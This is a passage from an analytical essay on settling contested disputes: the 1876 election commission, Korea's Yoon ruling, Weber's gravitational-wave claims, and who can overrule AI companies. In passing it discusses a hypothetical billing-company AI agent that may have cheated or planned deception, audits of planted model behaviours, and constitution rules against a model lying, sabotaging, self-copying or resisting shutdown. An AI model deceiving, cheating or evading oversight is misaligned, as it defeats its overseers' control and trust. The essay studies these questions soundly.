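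Just as the bill passed, the Illinois legislature elected Davis to the United States Senate, and he declined to serve on the Commission. The remaining justices whom the four could choose were all Republicans. They picked Joseph Bradley, and many Democrats accepted him as the fairest of those available. The four justices gave no reason for the choice in their letter announcing it, which is in the Congressional Record.

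### What the eight votes decided

Tilden's lawyers asked the Commission to look behind the official returns and find out whether the state boards had counted honestly. Hayes's lawyers answered that it had to accept each state's official result. In the first case, Florida's, the Commission ruled by 8 to 7 that it could not hear evidence from outside the certificates to show that the state's board had appointed the wrong electors. It also disregarded everything Florida's authorities had done after the electors voted on 6 December, including a state court's ruling for Tilden's electors and a newly elected Democratic governor's certification of them.

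The eight Republicans signed the decision. The Senate upheld it and the House rejected it, so it stood. The Commission then awarded Hayes the disputed votes of Louisiana, Oregon and South Carolina by the same majority, finishing on 28 February.

A respectable legal argument supported the ruling. The Constitution lets each state appoint electors as its legislature directs, and the Southern legislatures had given the final count to the boards. In the Louisiana case the majority held that Congress had no jurisdiction to re-examine the boards' findings. Time was also short, because the new president had to take office on 4 March. The Commission could hardly have investigated thousands of ballots and many allegations of violence in three states within a month.

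The majority did not apply its rule with perfect consistency. In Florida the Commission considered evidence about whether one elector had held a federal post and found it insufficient, but nine days later, in Louisiana, it refused to hear evidence of that kind at all. The Oregon ruling is easier to reconcile with Florida's. The majority set aside the governor's certificate for Cronin because state law assigned the count to the secretary of state, whose figures put Watts 1,049 votes ahead, so in both cases the state's own counting officers prevailed.

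The Commission decided which certificates Congress should count, but not which candidate had won the most votes. Historians still disagree about that, partly because they are asking different questions. Roy Morris, whose book is one of two on the election reviewed in Nagle's article, concludes that Tilden almost certainly won Louisiana, probably won Florida and perhaps won South Carolina. Morris is asking who won among the people who managed to vote. History Is Now Magazine's *The Disputed US Presidential Election of 1876* (2024) quotes the historian Eric Foner, who says that Hayes would have won easily if the election in the South had been fair and peaceful. Foner also counts the Black voters whom Democrats had kept from the polls by force. The billing company would leave a similar gap if its contract made one evaluator's signed report binding, because it would know which report to follow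 but not whether that evaluator had read the log correctly.

The party-line votes are good evidence for the strong form of the social-choice claim. Fourteen members of the Electoral Commission voted exactly as their parties expected, even though this meant that Republicans, who had recently fought a war to enforce federal authority, defended the right of states to make the final decision, while Democrats wanted a federal body to investigate the states.

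Bradley's vote is less clear. The other book Nagle reviews is by William Rehnquist, then chief justice of the United States, who had helped decide the disputed election of 2000. Rehnquist quotes Davis as agreeing with Bradley's legal conclusion, and adds that both parties in Congress had largely accepted the same principle before the election, when nobody knew whom it would help. A neutral fifteenth member might therefore have reached the same result. But Democrats would have found an 8–7 defeat much easier to accept if Davis had cast the deciding vote.

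### Why the Democrats gave way

House Democrats could not overturn the Commission's decisions, but they tried to prevent Congress from finishing the count before 4 March. They raised baseless objections to Hayes's electors in Vermont and Wisconsin and used the debates to waste time. The obstruction collapsed when the Speaker, Samuel Randall, who was also a Democrat, refused to allow further delaying motions. At about four in the morning on 2 March, Ferry announced that Hayes had won by 185 votes to 184. The next day the House passed a resolution declaring that Tilden had been "duly elected", but the Democrats, like Hart's players, abided by a ruling they believed to be wrong, and Hayes took office peacefully.

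They had several reasons to do so. They had supported the Commission by ten to one, so they could not easily claim it had no right to decide. Stopping the count would also have left the country without an agreed president and with no better procedure for choosing one.

The remaining alternative was force, only 11 years after the end of the Civil War. An article on the history site Bunk describes armed supporters ready to march on Washington for Tilden, and the former Union general George McClellan wrote privately that any attempt to keep Tilden from office must be met with force. Edward Foley, a historian of disputed elections, writes on Election Law Blog that President Ulysses Grant prepared for martial law in case Tilden and Hayes both held inaugurations. Tilden kept his distance from plans for an uprising, which probably mattered a great deal, because his supporters could not install a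 president who would not cooperate.

Many textbooks give another explanation, which the historian C. Vann Woodward argued for in 1951. He said that Southern Democrats let Hayes take office in return for a promise to withdraw federal troops from the South. Leaders of both parties met on 26 February 1877 at the Wormley Hotel in Washington to discuss what Hayes would do as president, but Morris thinks their agreement mostly acknowledged what was going to happen anyway.

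Lawyers, Guns & Money's *On the So-Called Compromise of 1877* (2021) quotes a later article by the historians Erik Alexander and Rachel Shelden, who go further and write that there was probably no negotiation in Congress after the Commission met. They add that Southern Democrats kept urging Tilden to contest the result, and that some federal troops stayed in the South for years.

The dates also limit what a bargain could have done. The Commission had already decided Florida, Louisiana and Oregon by the time of the hotel meeting on 26 February, so the meeting could not have influenced those rulings. At most it could have persuaded some Democrats to stop obstructing the count a few days sooner. That might still have mattered with 4 March so close, but it falls well short of the two parties trading the presidency for the end of Reconstruction, the federal effort to remake the South after the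 war.

### Those whom the settlement left out

Whether or not there was a bargain, Black Southerners suffered most from what followed. In April 1877 Hayes ordered the troops protecting the Republican governments of South Carolina and Louisiana back to their barracks, and Democrats took over both states. Over the following decades, Southern governments imposed segregation and used violence, fraud and new voting laws to keep most Black citizens from the polls. Effective federal protection of their right to vote did not return until 1965. Earl Warren, a former chief justice, wrote in 1972 that the politicians who settled the election had "totally abandoned" the people for whom the Civil War had been fought.

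Warren accepted Woodward's account of a bargain, but blame for the end of Reconstruction is probably more widely shared than that account implies. Democrats had already regained power in most Southern states by 1876, Northern voters were losing interest in keeping troops there, and a victory for Tilden would hardly have protected Black voters better. The settlement did not end Reconstruction by itself, but it let the two parties make peace without protecting the people most at risk.

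The Commission's design made this omission easy. Congress had carefully balanced Republicans against Democrats, but none of the 15 members was Black, and neither were the politicians who met at the Wormley Hotel. Hayes's lawyers had reason to defend Black citizens' votes only as far as those votes helped Hayes. Their main argument, that the Commission should not look behind the returns, also worked against a full account of what had happened to Black voters. By accepting it, the Commission excluded evidence of both Democratic violence and Republican fraud, and it made no finding about either.

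Democrats in Congress had voted for the Commission and argued their case before it, so there was some basis for holding them to its decision. Most Black Southerners had no comparable role, and after 1877 they steadily lost the vote, which they might have used to change the outcome. The people harmed most by the settlement were largely not the ones who had accepted it, so its peaceful acceptance in Washington is weak evidence that it was fair.

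### The laws of 1887 and 2022

Congress took ten years to agree on permanent rules. The Electoral Count Act of 1887 encouraged states to settle their own disputes. If a state resolved a dispute at least six days before its electors met, under laws it had passed before election day, Congress had to treat the result as conclusive. Lawyers called this the safe harbour. If a state still sent rival certificates and the two houses disagreed, Congress would count the votes the state's governor had certified.

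This tiebreaker, applied literally to 1876, would probably have made Tilden president. Oregon's governor had certified Cronin, and the secretary of state had finished the official count only two days before the electors met, too late to qualify for the safe harbour. Cronin's vote would have given Tilden the 185th electoral vote he needed. A fixed rule spares Congress from inventing a tribunal during a dispute, but it can still produce a result that most people would consider wrong.

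The Act was also badly written. Point of Order's *President Hastert and Other Symptoms of a Constitutional Crisis* (2016) imagines that Florida's courts had ruled in 2000 that Al Gore had won the state. House Republicans could have argued that the safe harbour did not apply because the governor had not certified the ruling, or because the courts had departed from the law in force on election day. The Act did not make clear whether the first argument was correct. The Supreme Court stopped Florida's recount before Congress had to decide these questions. In a dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer recalled that five justices had served on the Commission of 1877 and wrote that their participation "did not lend that process legitimacy."

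The weaknesses became dangerous after the 2020 election. Balkin (2023), in *Our Continuing Constitutional Crisis*, recounts that President Donald Trump arranged for false sets of electors and pressed Vice President Mike Pence, who presided over the count, to change the result. Pence refused. Under the 1887 Act, one senator and one representative could force both houses to debate an objection, and Trump's allies did this for two states. A crowd of his supporters interrupted the first debate by attacking the Capitol.

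The Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022 closed many of these gaps. It makes the vice president's role ministerial, with no power to accept or reject votes. Each state's governor, or another official named in state law before the election, must certify the electors by a fixed date. A candidate who challenges a certification on federal grounds can go to a three-judge panel and then directly to the Supreme Court. Congress must accept a certificate as the courts have corrected it. Members can now object only that a state did not lawfully certify its electors or that an elector did not vote properly, and an objection needs the support of a fifth of each house. Even then, Congress can exclude a vote only if both houses agree.

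The law moves most of the argument from Congress to the courts, and to a time before the electoral votes are counted. In January 2025 Vice President Kamala Harris presided over the count that confirmed her own defeat, and nobody objected. This was an easy test of the law because she had conceded two months earlier.

Point of Order's *Nobody for President* (2016) describes law professor John Harrison's view that the Constitution gives no one, including Congress, the authority to judge electoral votes. On this view, Congress in 1877 acted as an extraordinary political body that had to find a solution outside the Constitution. If Harrison is right, a majority in both houses that wanted to ignore the 2022 Act could argue that no earlier Congress had the power to bind it.

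### What kind of crisis it was

Levinson and Balkin (2008), in *Constitutional Crises*, an article that appeared in its final form in 2009, distinguish a crisis from an ordinary disagreement about what a constitution means. In their view, a constitution's central purpose is to keep struggles for power within agreed limits, and a crisis occurs when it threatens to fail at this. They describe three types:

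- **Type One:** leaders openly violate the constitution because they believe that circumstances require it.
- **Type Two:** everyone follows the constitution as they understand it, and this leads to disaster.
- **Type Three:** people disagree about the constitution so strongly that they go beyond lawsuits and ordinary protest, and use or threaten force.

Balkin later described a special case of Type Two in which a constitution does not specify who has the power to act and the government is paralysed. This case best fits the winter of 1876–77. Ferry's supporters and the House Democrats both claimed to be following the Constitution, and the government could not proceed while both insisted on their readings. The armed men who wanted to install Tilden could have turned the dispute into a Type Three crisis, but the Commission probably prevented that. Balkin observes that Type Two crises tend to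 be short because somebody soon finds a theory that permits action. The phrase "the same powers, if any," served this purpose in 1877 by letting Congress hand over a power it could not agree it had.

*A Typology of Constitutional Crises* (Whittington, 2023) describes an even closer fit, the "formal operational crisis", in which people follow all the correct procedures and arrive at conflicting results. A constitution can prevent this by naming one body to choose between the results, but the American Constitution had not done so.

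### South Korea's ready-made arbiter

South Korea's constitution does name a body to decide whether to remove a president, the Constitutional Court. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got into the building and voted to end martial law within hours. On 14 December they impeached Yoon, which suspended his powers and sent the case to the court. Yoon maintained that he had acted within his authority. By Balkin's later definition, the episode was closest to a Type One crisis, because he thinks a leader can cause one while professing loyalty to the constitution.

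The political parties fought over the court's membership, as Americans had fought over the Commission's. Only six of the nine seats were filled, and removal required six votes, so one justice could have kept Yoon in office. The acting president, Han Duck-soo, refused to appoint three justices whom the Assembly had chosen, and the Assembly impeached him too. Han's replacement appointed two of the three. In January some of Yoon's supporters stormed a different court in Seoul after it approved his detention.

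On 4 April 2025 all eight justices voted to remove Yoon, including one he had nominated. Yoon lost office immediately and left the presidential residence a week later. His party accepted the ruling, and in June voters elected the opposition's candidate, Lee Jae-myung. The unanimous ruling counts against the strong form of the social-choice claim, because some justices ruled against the side that had put them forward.

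The court also had a record that the Commission of 1877 lacked. It had refused to remove one president in 2004 and had removed another in 2017, so the parties knew that it could rule either way and roughly how serious a violation had to be to justify removal. Its task was easier in one respect, because much of the country had watched the events of 3 December live and few people disputed the main facts. Yoon was also in a weak position to resist, because many soldiers had been reluctant to carry out his orders that night and most South Koreans told pollsters they wanted him removed.

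## The gravitational-wave controversy of the 1970s

In the early 1970s, physicists disagreed about whether Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland had detected gravitational waves. Nobody had the power to end the dispute, whereas South Korea's constitution gave its justices the final say in the dispute over Yoon. By 1975 almost all of the physicists treated the question as settled, although Weber never conceded. Sociologists and philosophers have argued ever since about whether the evidence settled it.

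### Weber's bars

Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts that violent movements of mass, such as the collapse of a star, send out waves that very slightly stretch and squeeze everything they pass through. Physicists measure a wave by its strain, which is the change in an object's length divided by its original length.

*The Search for Gravitational Waves* describes Weber's detector as an aluminium bar weighing about a ton, hung in a vacuum tank on mountings that absorbed vibration. A wave with a frequency of about 1,660 cycles a second would make the bar ring, and crystals bonded around its middle would turn the ringing into an electrical signal. The smallest strain the detector could register from a very short pulse was about 10⁻¹⁶, which would change the length of a 1.5-metre bar by about a tenth of the width of a proton.

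Heat and stray disturbances also make a bar ring, so Weber used two, one in Maryland and one about 1,000 kilometres away at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. He counted the moments when both signals jumped together. In 1969 he calculated how many of these coincidences to expect by chance and reported that chance was extremely unlikely to explain them all. In 1970 he added a more direct check by shifting one bar's record in time and counting again. A real wave reaches both bars almost at once, so it cannot produce coincidences when one record is shifted. Weber found far more coincidences with the records aligned than shifted, and by then he was reporting about one event a day.

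This was about 1,000 times the rate physicists expected from calculations based on Einstein's theory, according to *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, a Nautilus essay by Allan Franklin, a physicist who studies the history and philosophy of experiments. The energy required was a bigger problem. Weber thought the waves came from the centre of the galaxy. To produce pulses that strong and frequent from that distance, the galaxy would have to turn roughly a thousand suns' worth of mass into waves every year. At that rate, 100 billion suns' worth would last 100 million years, about a hundredth of the galaxy's age. *Terrestrial Laser Interferometers* (2021) notes that most of the Milky Way's mass would have become gravitational waves.

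Theorists could imagine that the sources were much closer than assumed, that they beamed their waves toward the Earth, or that the galaxy had become active only recently. The energy calculation therefore made Weber's claim unlikely without refuting it, and several groups thought the claim credible enough to test.

### The failed replications

About ten groups tried to repeat the result, and *The Past, Present and Future of the Resonant-Mass Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2010) reports that none could. Richard Garwin and James Levine at IBM saw nothing in 18 days with a bar tuned to 1,695 cycles a second. Anthony Tyson at Bell Labs saw nothing in three months with a bar tuned to 710 cycles a second, as Physics Today's *No gravity-wave confirmation by the new experiments* (1973) reported.

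The IBM team had only one bar, so it could not confirm a wave by finding a coincidence, but it could rule out large pulses. In *Single gravity-wave detector results contrasted with previous coincidence Detections* (1973), Garwin and Levine used Weber's own figures to rule them out. Weber had found ten coincidences in the aligned records for every one in the shifted records. To produce such a clear excess, the daily pulses would have needed enough energy for IBM's bar to register them. Garwin and Levine concluded that Weber's events were not gravitational waves, or that such waves had become rarer or weaker by 1973.

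Ronald Drever's group in Glasgow found that pulses lasting less than a few milliseconds were too rare to account for Weber's signals, according to *A brief history of gravitational wave research* (2016). The group also tested Weber's suggested explanation for the excess energy, which was that a bar might store energy that a weak wave could release, so that the bar magnified the wave. For two months the group fed its detector pulses too small to notice, and none of them became noticeable. It then fed in five larger pulses in quick succession. If the bar had been releasing stored energy, the first pulse should have produced a bigger response than the last, but all five responses looked the same.

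Each of these detectors differed from Weber's in some way, so people could argue that the difference explained the failure. In Germany, Peter Kafka and Lise Schnupp made their experiment as similar to Weber's as they could. They published their negative result in 1978, by which time they thought the matter had long been obvious.

### Errors in the analysis and Garwin's challenge

The critics also found mistakes in how Weber had processed the data. The most damaging arose after he enlisted David Douglass of the University of Rochester, who had built another bar, as a collaborator. Weber compared a Maryland record with one from Rochester and reported an excess of coincidences. But one laboratory had labelled its record in local time and the other in Greenwich time, so the data he had lined up were recorded four hours apart, and no gravitational wave could have caused the excess.

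Douglass also found a programming error that created false coincidences between the two bars, and Weber admitted it. The error could account for the excess in one five-day stretch of data from June 1973.

A subtler problem was the threshold, the size a jump had to reach before it counted. Levine showed with a computer simulation that someone who tries several thresholds and keeps the one that gives the best result can find a signal in pure noise. Tyson told Physical Review Focus that Weber knew little about data analysis, and the magazine's article *A Fleeting Detection of Gravitational Waves* adds that Weber's criteria for a coincidence turned out to be partly subjective.

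Garwin, who had worked on the design of the first hydrogen bomb, made these criticisms impossible to ignore. Inside Science reports that, as Douglass recalled it, Weber had once planned to publish a retraction, and Garwin acted because none appeared. At a conference in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in June 1974, Garwin offered to skip his talk if Weber or Douglass, who were both sitting in the front row, would stand up and admit the error. Neither did, so he gave it. That December he repeated his conclusion in a letter in Physics Today, *Detection of gravity waves challenged*, which states that Weber's group had published "no credible evidence at all".

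### The experimenter's regress

The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed many of the physicists during the dispute and gave the best-known account of it in his 1985 book *Changing Order*. He wanted to know how the physicists could tell that Weber was wrong when nobody had ever detected a gravitational wave, though he did not claim that Weber was right.

Scientists usually check a new instrument by seeing whether it gives the right result. Here the right result depended on whether strong gravitational waves were reaching the Earth. Physicists needed a good detector to find that out, but they judged a detector good if it gave the right result. If strong waves existed, Weber's bars worked and the detectors that found nothing had failed; otherwise, the reverse was true. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress.

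Physicists normally escape such a circle by calibrating the instrument, which means checking whether it responds to a known signal. Several groups did this by giving their bars pulses of known energy. Their detectors registered the pulses, but the pulses did not show up when the data were analyzed by Weber's method. Collins objected that the test assumed what was in dispute, namely that a gravitational wave acts on a bar in much the same way as an artificial push.

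Weber had made a similar argument. The critics used a linear algorithm, and Weber agreed that it was better at finding short pulses. But his nonlinear algorithm showed a strong excess in some long stretches of his data where theirs showed essentially nothing. He inferred that real waves came in longer pulses than the ones used for calibration.

Collins argued that physicists had to end the regress by some means other than experiment. Those he interviewed disagreed about which experiments were competent and which of Weber's faults was the serious one. Collins thought that the negative results, none of them decisive alone, settled the matter because Garwin campaigned so forcefully. After that, physicists stopped taking positive results seriously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) summarises Collins's view as being that scientists end the regress through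 negotiation, influenced by their careers, their interests and what seems useful for future work.

### Franklin's reply

Franklin answered in 1994 that the physicists had made a reasoned judgment. The critics had exchanged data and analysis programs and confirmed one another's results. They had run Weber's preferred algorithm on their own data and still found nothing, and they had searched specifically for longer pulses. Levine pointed out that Weber's algorithm could turn one large pulse into several coincidences, and that it would multiply noise just as much as signal. Franklin accepted that physicists had no formal rule for how many errors or failed replications were enough, but he did not think a judgment needed such a rule to be reasonable.

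In a reply the same year, Collins argued that Franklin had reconstructed the case from published papers, which make the winners' reasons look more conclusive than they had seemed at the time. He still maintained that calibration depends on the substitute signal resembling the real one. Franklin partly conceded this. In *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he describes the gravitational-wave case as not at all typical of physics, because in most experiments the substitute is clearly adequate.

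The four-hour error is the best evidence for Franklin's side because it does not depend on calibration. Researchers could tell that records four hours apart should show no excess without knowing what a gravitational wave looked like or whether any existed, yet the method found one. Collins's circle is therefore less complete than it appears, since researchers can sometimes discredit an instrument before they know the answer to the main question. The billing company could run a similar test by randomly shuffling the actions in its agent's log. If a tool still reported a coherent plan to deceive, the company would have good reason to distrust it, even without knowing what deceptive intent looks like inside a model.

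But discrediting Weber's analysis did not prove that strong waves were absent. To conclude that, physicists relied on the detectors that had found no signal, and they had to assume that a real wave would have moved those bars as the calibration pulses did. Collins is right that this was an assumption, but it was well supported. The theory that predicted gravitational waves also described how they would act on a bar, and without that theory there would have been little reason to call Weber's signals gravitational waves.

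Collins is also right about how the dispute ended. In 1976 Weber and his colleagues published a detailed defence, which showed that the excess was more than three standard deviations above chance over a wide range of thresholds. Franklin acknowledges that nobody in the field tried to answer it. Physicists had decided that Weber's work no longer deserved the effort, a judgment about his credibility as much as about his data. This was reasonable after the earlier errors, but a better argument from Weber would probably have gone unanswered too.

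The case counts against the strong form of the social-choice claim. Douglass had joined as Weber's collaborator, and the other groups had spent years building detectors in the hope of sharing in a great discovery, yet they reported finding nothing. The failure did not ruin them, since they could argue that it showed the need for more sensitive detectors. The weak form holds up better, because Weber saw the same evidence and was not persuaded. He kept receiving some funding and defended his results until he died in 2000.

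### The detection of 2015

On 14 September 2015 the two detectors of LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory, recorded a gravitational wave. The detectors are about 3,000 kilometres apart, in Louisiana and Washington State. Each splits a laser beam between two four-kilometre arms at right angles. A passing wave lengthens one arm while shortening the other, which changes how the light combines when it returns.

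The signal reached the detectors seven milliseconds apart and had almost the same shape in both. Its frequency rose from 35 to about 250 cycles a second in a fifth of a second, as theory predicts for two black holes spiralling into each other. The peak strain was about 10⁻²¹, 100,000 times smaller than the smallest strain Weber's bars could detect. To estimate how often noise could imitate such a signal, LIGO's scientists shifted one detector's record against the other's, as Weber had done, and calculated that it would happen less than once in 203,000 years.

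The LIGO collaboration had also rehearsed a detection. In September 2010 a few members secretly moved the mirrors of an earlier version of LIGO to imitate a gravitational wave. The other members knew only that such a "blind injection" might happen at some point. They spent six months analysing the signal and wrote a paper announcing a discovery, then opened an envelope in March 2011 and learned that the signal was fake. The exercise gave them a test with a known answer, much as the planted behaviours in *AuditBench* did for auditors of AI models. It also gave people who very much wanted a discovery a reason to doubt every candidate. The injection system was not yet in use when the 2015 signal arrived, but the scientists still checked that nobody had planted the signal and even considered whether a hacker could have done so.

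LIGO announced the result in February 2016, and most physicists accepted it within days. The evidence was far better than Weber's, but the claim was also much easier to believe. Since the late 1970s, astronomers had known of a pair of dead stars whose orbit was shrinking at the rate Einstein's theory predicts if it loses energy to gravitational waves. LIGO's signal also agreed with physicists' theory, which Weber had asked them to doubt. Few rivals were left to object, because more than 1,000 scientists, including many of the field's experts, had signed the paper.

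In 2017 a group at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen criticized the result, arguing that the noise in the two detectors was suspiciously similar. Because LIGO had published the data, other researchers could check this claim, and they found no significant correlation. In August that year, LIGO and the European detector Virgo recorded the merger of two neutron stars. A satellite detected a burst of gamma rays 1.7 seconds after the merger, and telescopes then found a fading light in the same part of the sky. These observations provided a check that did not depend on artificial signals.

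LIGO confirmed Weber's belief that detectors on Earth could pick up gravitational waves, which his critics had never denied. It also makes his reported signals even harder to believe. LIGO is less sensitive at Weber's frequency than at lower ones but still thousands of times more sensitive than his bars, so daily pulses like those he described would be unmistakable. However, no later detector can show what passed through Maryland in 1969, so LIGO cannot exclude the possibility, which Garwin and Levine had left open, that the waves had faded by 1973. As in 1975, the main reasons to reject it are the implausible energy the waves would have needed and the errors in Weber's analysis.

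The four-hour error is better evidence than the 2015 result that the physicists of 1975 had reasoned well, because they knew about the error at the time. The 2015 result does not show that they had reasoned well, since people can reach a correct verdict for bad reasons.

### Five ways a controversy can end

In *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987), the philosopher Tom Beauchamp named the different ways a controversy can end. The chapter, published in Tristram Engelhardt and Arthur Caplan's edited collection *Scientific Controversies*, treats closure as an outcome and distinguishes controversies that people resolve from those that stop without a resolution.

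A controversy ends by sound argument when evidence and reasoning establish the correct answer. It ends by consensus when the community agrees, whether or not it is right. It can end by procedure if people accept a rule for stopping, such as a vote or a court's judgment. It can die a natural death when people lose interest or money runs out, as partly happened with research on ape language. Finally, the parties can negotiate a settlement that each finds tolerable.

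A procedural ending can look strange in science, as one of the cases in Engelhardt and Caplan shows. In December 1973 the board of the American Psychiatric Association removed homosexuality from its list of mental disorders. Opponents forced a referendum, and in 1974 about 58% of the members who voted supported the board. Critics mocked deciding a medical question by ballot. But the members were voting partly on what should count as a disorder, which no experiment could have settled. Research had shown that many gay people were healthy and content, which made the old classification hard to defend but did not determine what should replace it.

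Weber's case ended in consensus, and Franklin would add that a sound argument produced that consensus. People who agree on the events of a controversy can still disagree about what kind of ending it had. Brian Martin, who studies scientific controversies, compares two accounts of the chemist Linus Pauling's claim that very large doses of vitamin C help cancer patients. In one, two controlled trials at the Mayo Clinic refuted Pauling. In the other, the researchers designed the trials around their own ideas of how a cancer drug should work, and the medical establishment then denied Pauling a platform and blocked further trials. To choose between these accounts, somebody has to judge whether the trials were a fair test, and Pauling and the Mayo Clinic disagreed about much the same question.

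### The science court

In 1967 Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist and engineer, proposed a separate procedure for scientific disputes that affect public policy, which newspapers later called the science court. The sociologist Allan Mazur, who helped develop it, describes its rise and fall in *The Science Court* (1993).

Scientists on each side would first list their factual claims and mark the ones that both sides accepted. They would then argue about the rest and question each other before a panel of judges, who would be scientists from outside the immediate field with no ties to either side. The judges could rule on how many cancers a given amount of radiation would cause, but elected politicians would decide how many were acceptable in exchange for electricity. *Proposed Science Court* specifies that each ruling would hold only until new evidence arose.

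A presidential task force backed an experiment in 1976, and about 250 people met in Leesburg, Virginia, to discuss it. The anthropologist Margaret Mead, the plan's most famous critic, attended and ended up endorsing a trial. By January 1977 the leaders of the main scientific societies had also endorsed one. Within days Jimmy Carter replaced Gerald Ford as president, and the new administration had other priorities. The plan's name had not helped, since it reminded people of the authorities who condemned Galileo. By 1993 Mazur thought the idea had even less chance, because professional lobbying groups had replaced many of the unruly protests that once made it seem urgent.

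Mazur and Kantrowitz did run small versions at universities. In one, Mazur acted as referee between scientists who disagreed about whether high-voltage power lines harmed health. The two sides had testified at the same hearings but had never discussed their differences directly. Mazur passed their written claims back and forth, and some of the disagreements disappeared once the scientists had reworded vague or extreme statements.

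Mazur found it easy in practice to separate facts from values, though critics had said nobody could. For example, people could ask whether leaking chemicals had made a neighbourhood ill without asking what anyone should do for the residents. Separating the two would be harder with a question such as whether the billing agent cheated.

The available data could not resolve the few factual disputes that remained after these exercises. Mazur concluded that the court needed only a referee to help both sides write down where they agreed and disagreed, since judges could only report that the answers were unknown. In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), the political theorist proposes a different kind of court, in which scientists argue for two opposing policies, such as a strict or a looser lockdown, and a jury of randomly chosen citizens picks one.

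Either version needs both sides to take part. In every trial Mazur knew of, the side losing the policy fight wanted to participate, and the winning side had to be persuaded, because a hearing could only weaken its position. A company already selling a disputed AI system would usually be on the winning side, so it would have little reason to volunteer.

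## Who can overrule an AI company

If an AI company will not agree to a hearing, someone else needs the power to compel it to take part. Its board, its staff or a government might have that power. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its strongest power, dismissing the chief executive, but had to reverse the decision within five days.

### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later set up a company to raise money from investors. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and its directors owed their duty to OpenAI's mission of developing AI for the benefit of humanity, not to the investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

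On Friday 17 November, four of the six members of OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive and Greg Brockman as chairman. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples. Brockman resigned from the company that day, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

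Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing the board to take Altman back. On Sunday night the board instead appointed a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear. Within hours Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group there. On Monday about 500 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned, and the count soon passed 700. The letter said Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever said he regretted his part in the removal. Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who had removed him to keep a seat.

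No rule gave the employees a vote on who ran the company. Their threat to leave worked because they could have continued much of the same work at Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power and already had broad rights to its technology. The board would have kept legal control of a company with almost no staff. Most of Ethereum's users had exercised a similar power when they moved to the new network in 2016.

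According to the employees' letter, the board had told managers that allowing the company to be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. That may have been true in principle, but if 700 people had moved to Microsoft, they would probably have built similar systems there with no nonprofit board above them. By holding out, the board could have lost the influence it was trying to exert over the technology.

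The outcome seems to favour the strong form of the social-choice claim, since the side with more power won. Many employees also had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. But the board had given the staff hardly any evidence, so nobody learned whether a well-documented charge would have changed their minds. WilmerHale, a law firm that investigated for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the board's decision to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety. Toner later gave a harsher account, saying that Altman had withheld information from the board for years.

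### The boards' powers now

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares in the new company and the right to appoint and remove its directors. Under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require extra safeguards for a model or stop its release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider the mission and disregard the shareholders' financial interests. If OpenAI breaks its commitments, the two attorneys general have clearer grounds to intervene than anyone outside the company had in 2023.

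Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body whose members have no financial stake in the company. The Trust can elect a majority of Anthropic's directors, but it doesn't approve models, so it would have to overrule management through those directors. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's terms without the trustees' consent.

Both bodies still depend on staff who could leave. A committee that halted a profitable release without giving reasons might face the same response as the 2023 board. If it published its reasons, employees would at least have something to weigh against their loyalty and their shares.

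### What the companies tell their models about authority

Claude's constitution describes the character and priorities Anthropic wants the model to have. Anthropic published it in January 2026 and has since amended it. Under the January version, if the people Claude answers to disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say by default.

Anthropic bases its final say over Claude on current laws and norms, which make it responsible for training and overseeing the model. It also argues that a model that chose a different overseer, or none, would already be behaving dangerously. It does not claim to be wiser than anyone else. Jackson made a similar point about the Supreme Court, whose rulings are final for reasons other than being right. Claude may decline to take part in something it finds seriously wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage the work, copy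 itself elsewhere or resist being shut down or retrained.

Claude is supposed to defer to Anthropic's official processes, and to stop helping if someone steals the model or a group inside the company tries to bypass those processes. But a model cannot always tell which procedure is the proper one. At OpenAI in November 2023, the directors had the legal authority, while nearly all the staff wanted them to leave. The rule works well when people in the company agree on which processes are official, but they might not agree during an internal struggle for control.

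OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, deals mainly with authority inside a conversation. It ranks instructions in a "chain of command": OpenAI's root rules, then its system-level instructions, then those of the developer who built the application, then the user's. No message can override a root rule, even one that claims to come from OpenAI. If two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing by default. An outsider who thinks OpenAI should withdraw a model cannot use this ranking to make it do so, because the ranking covers which instructions the model follows during a task.

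Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, explains why documents like these may not satisfy the public. Alignment concerns whether a system pursues suitable objectives and behaves safely, while legitimacy concerns who has the right to set those objectives and whether the people affected accept that right. Abiri's main comparison is with Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. The board's published reasoning can make those decisions less arbitrary, but it cannot justify Meta having so much power over public speech.

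Anthropic appeals to existing law to justify having the final say, which leaves room for a legislature to give it to someone else. At present, though, the law makes Anthropic responsible largely because it doesn't assign the decision to anyone. Abiri wants public law to constrain AI companies' rulebooks and to give affected people a way to challenge them.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

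A board can act only on dangers it knows about, and employees are often the first to know. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts.

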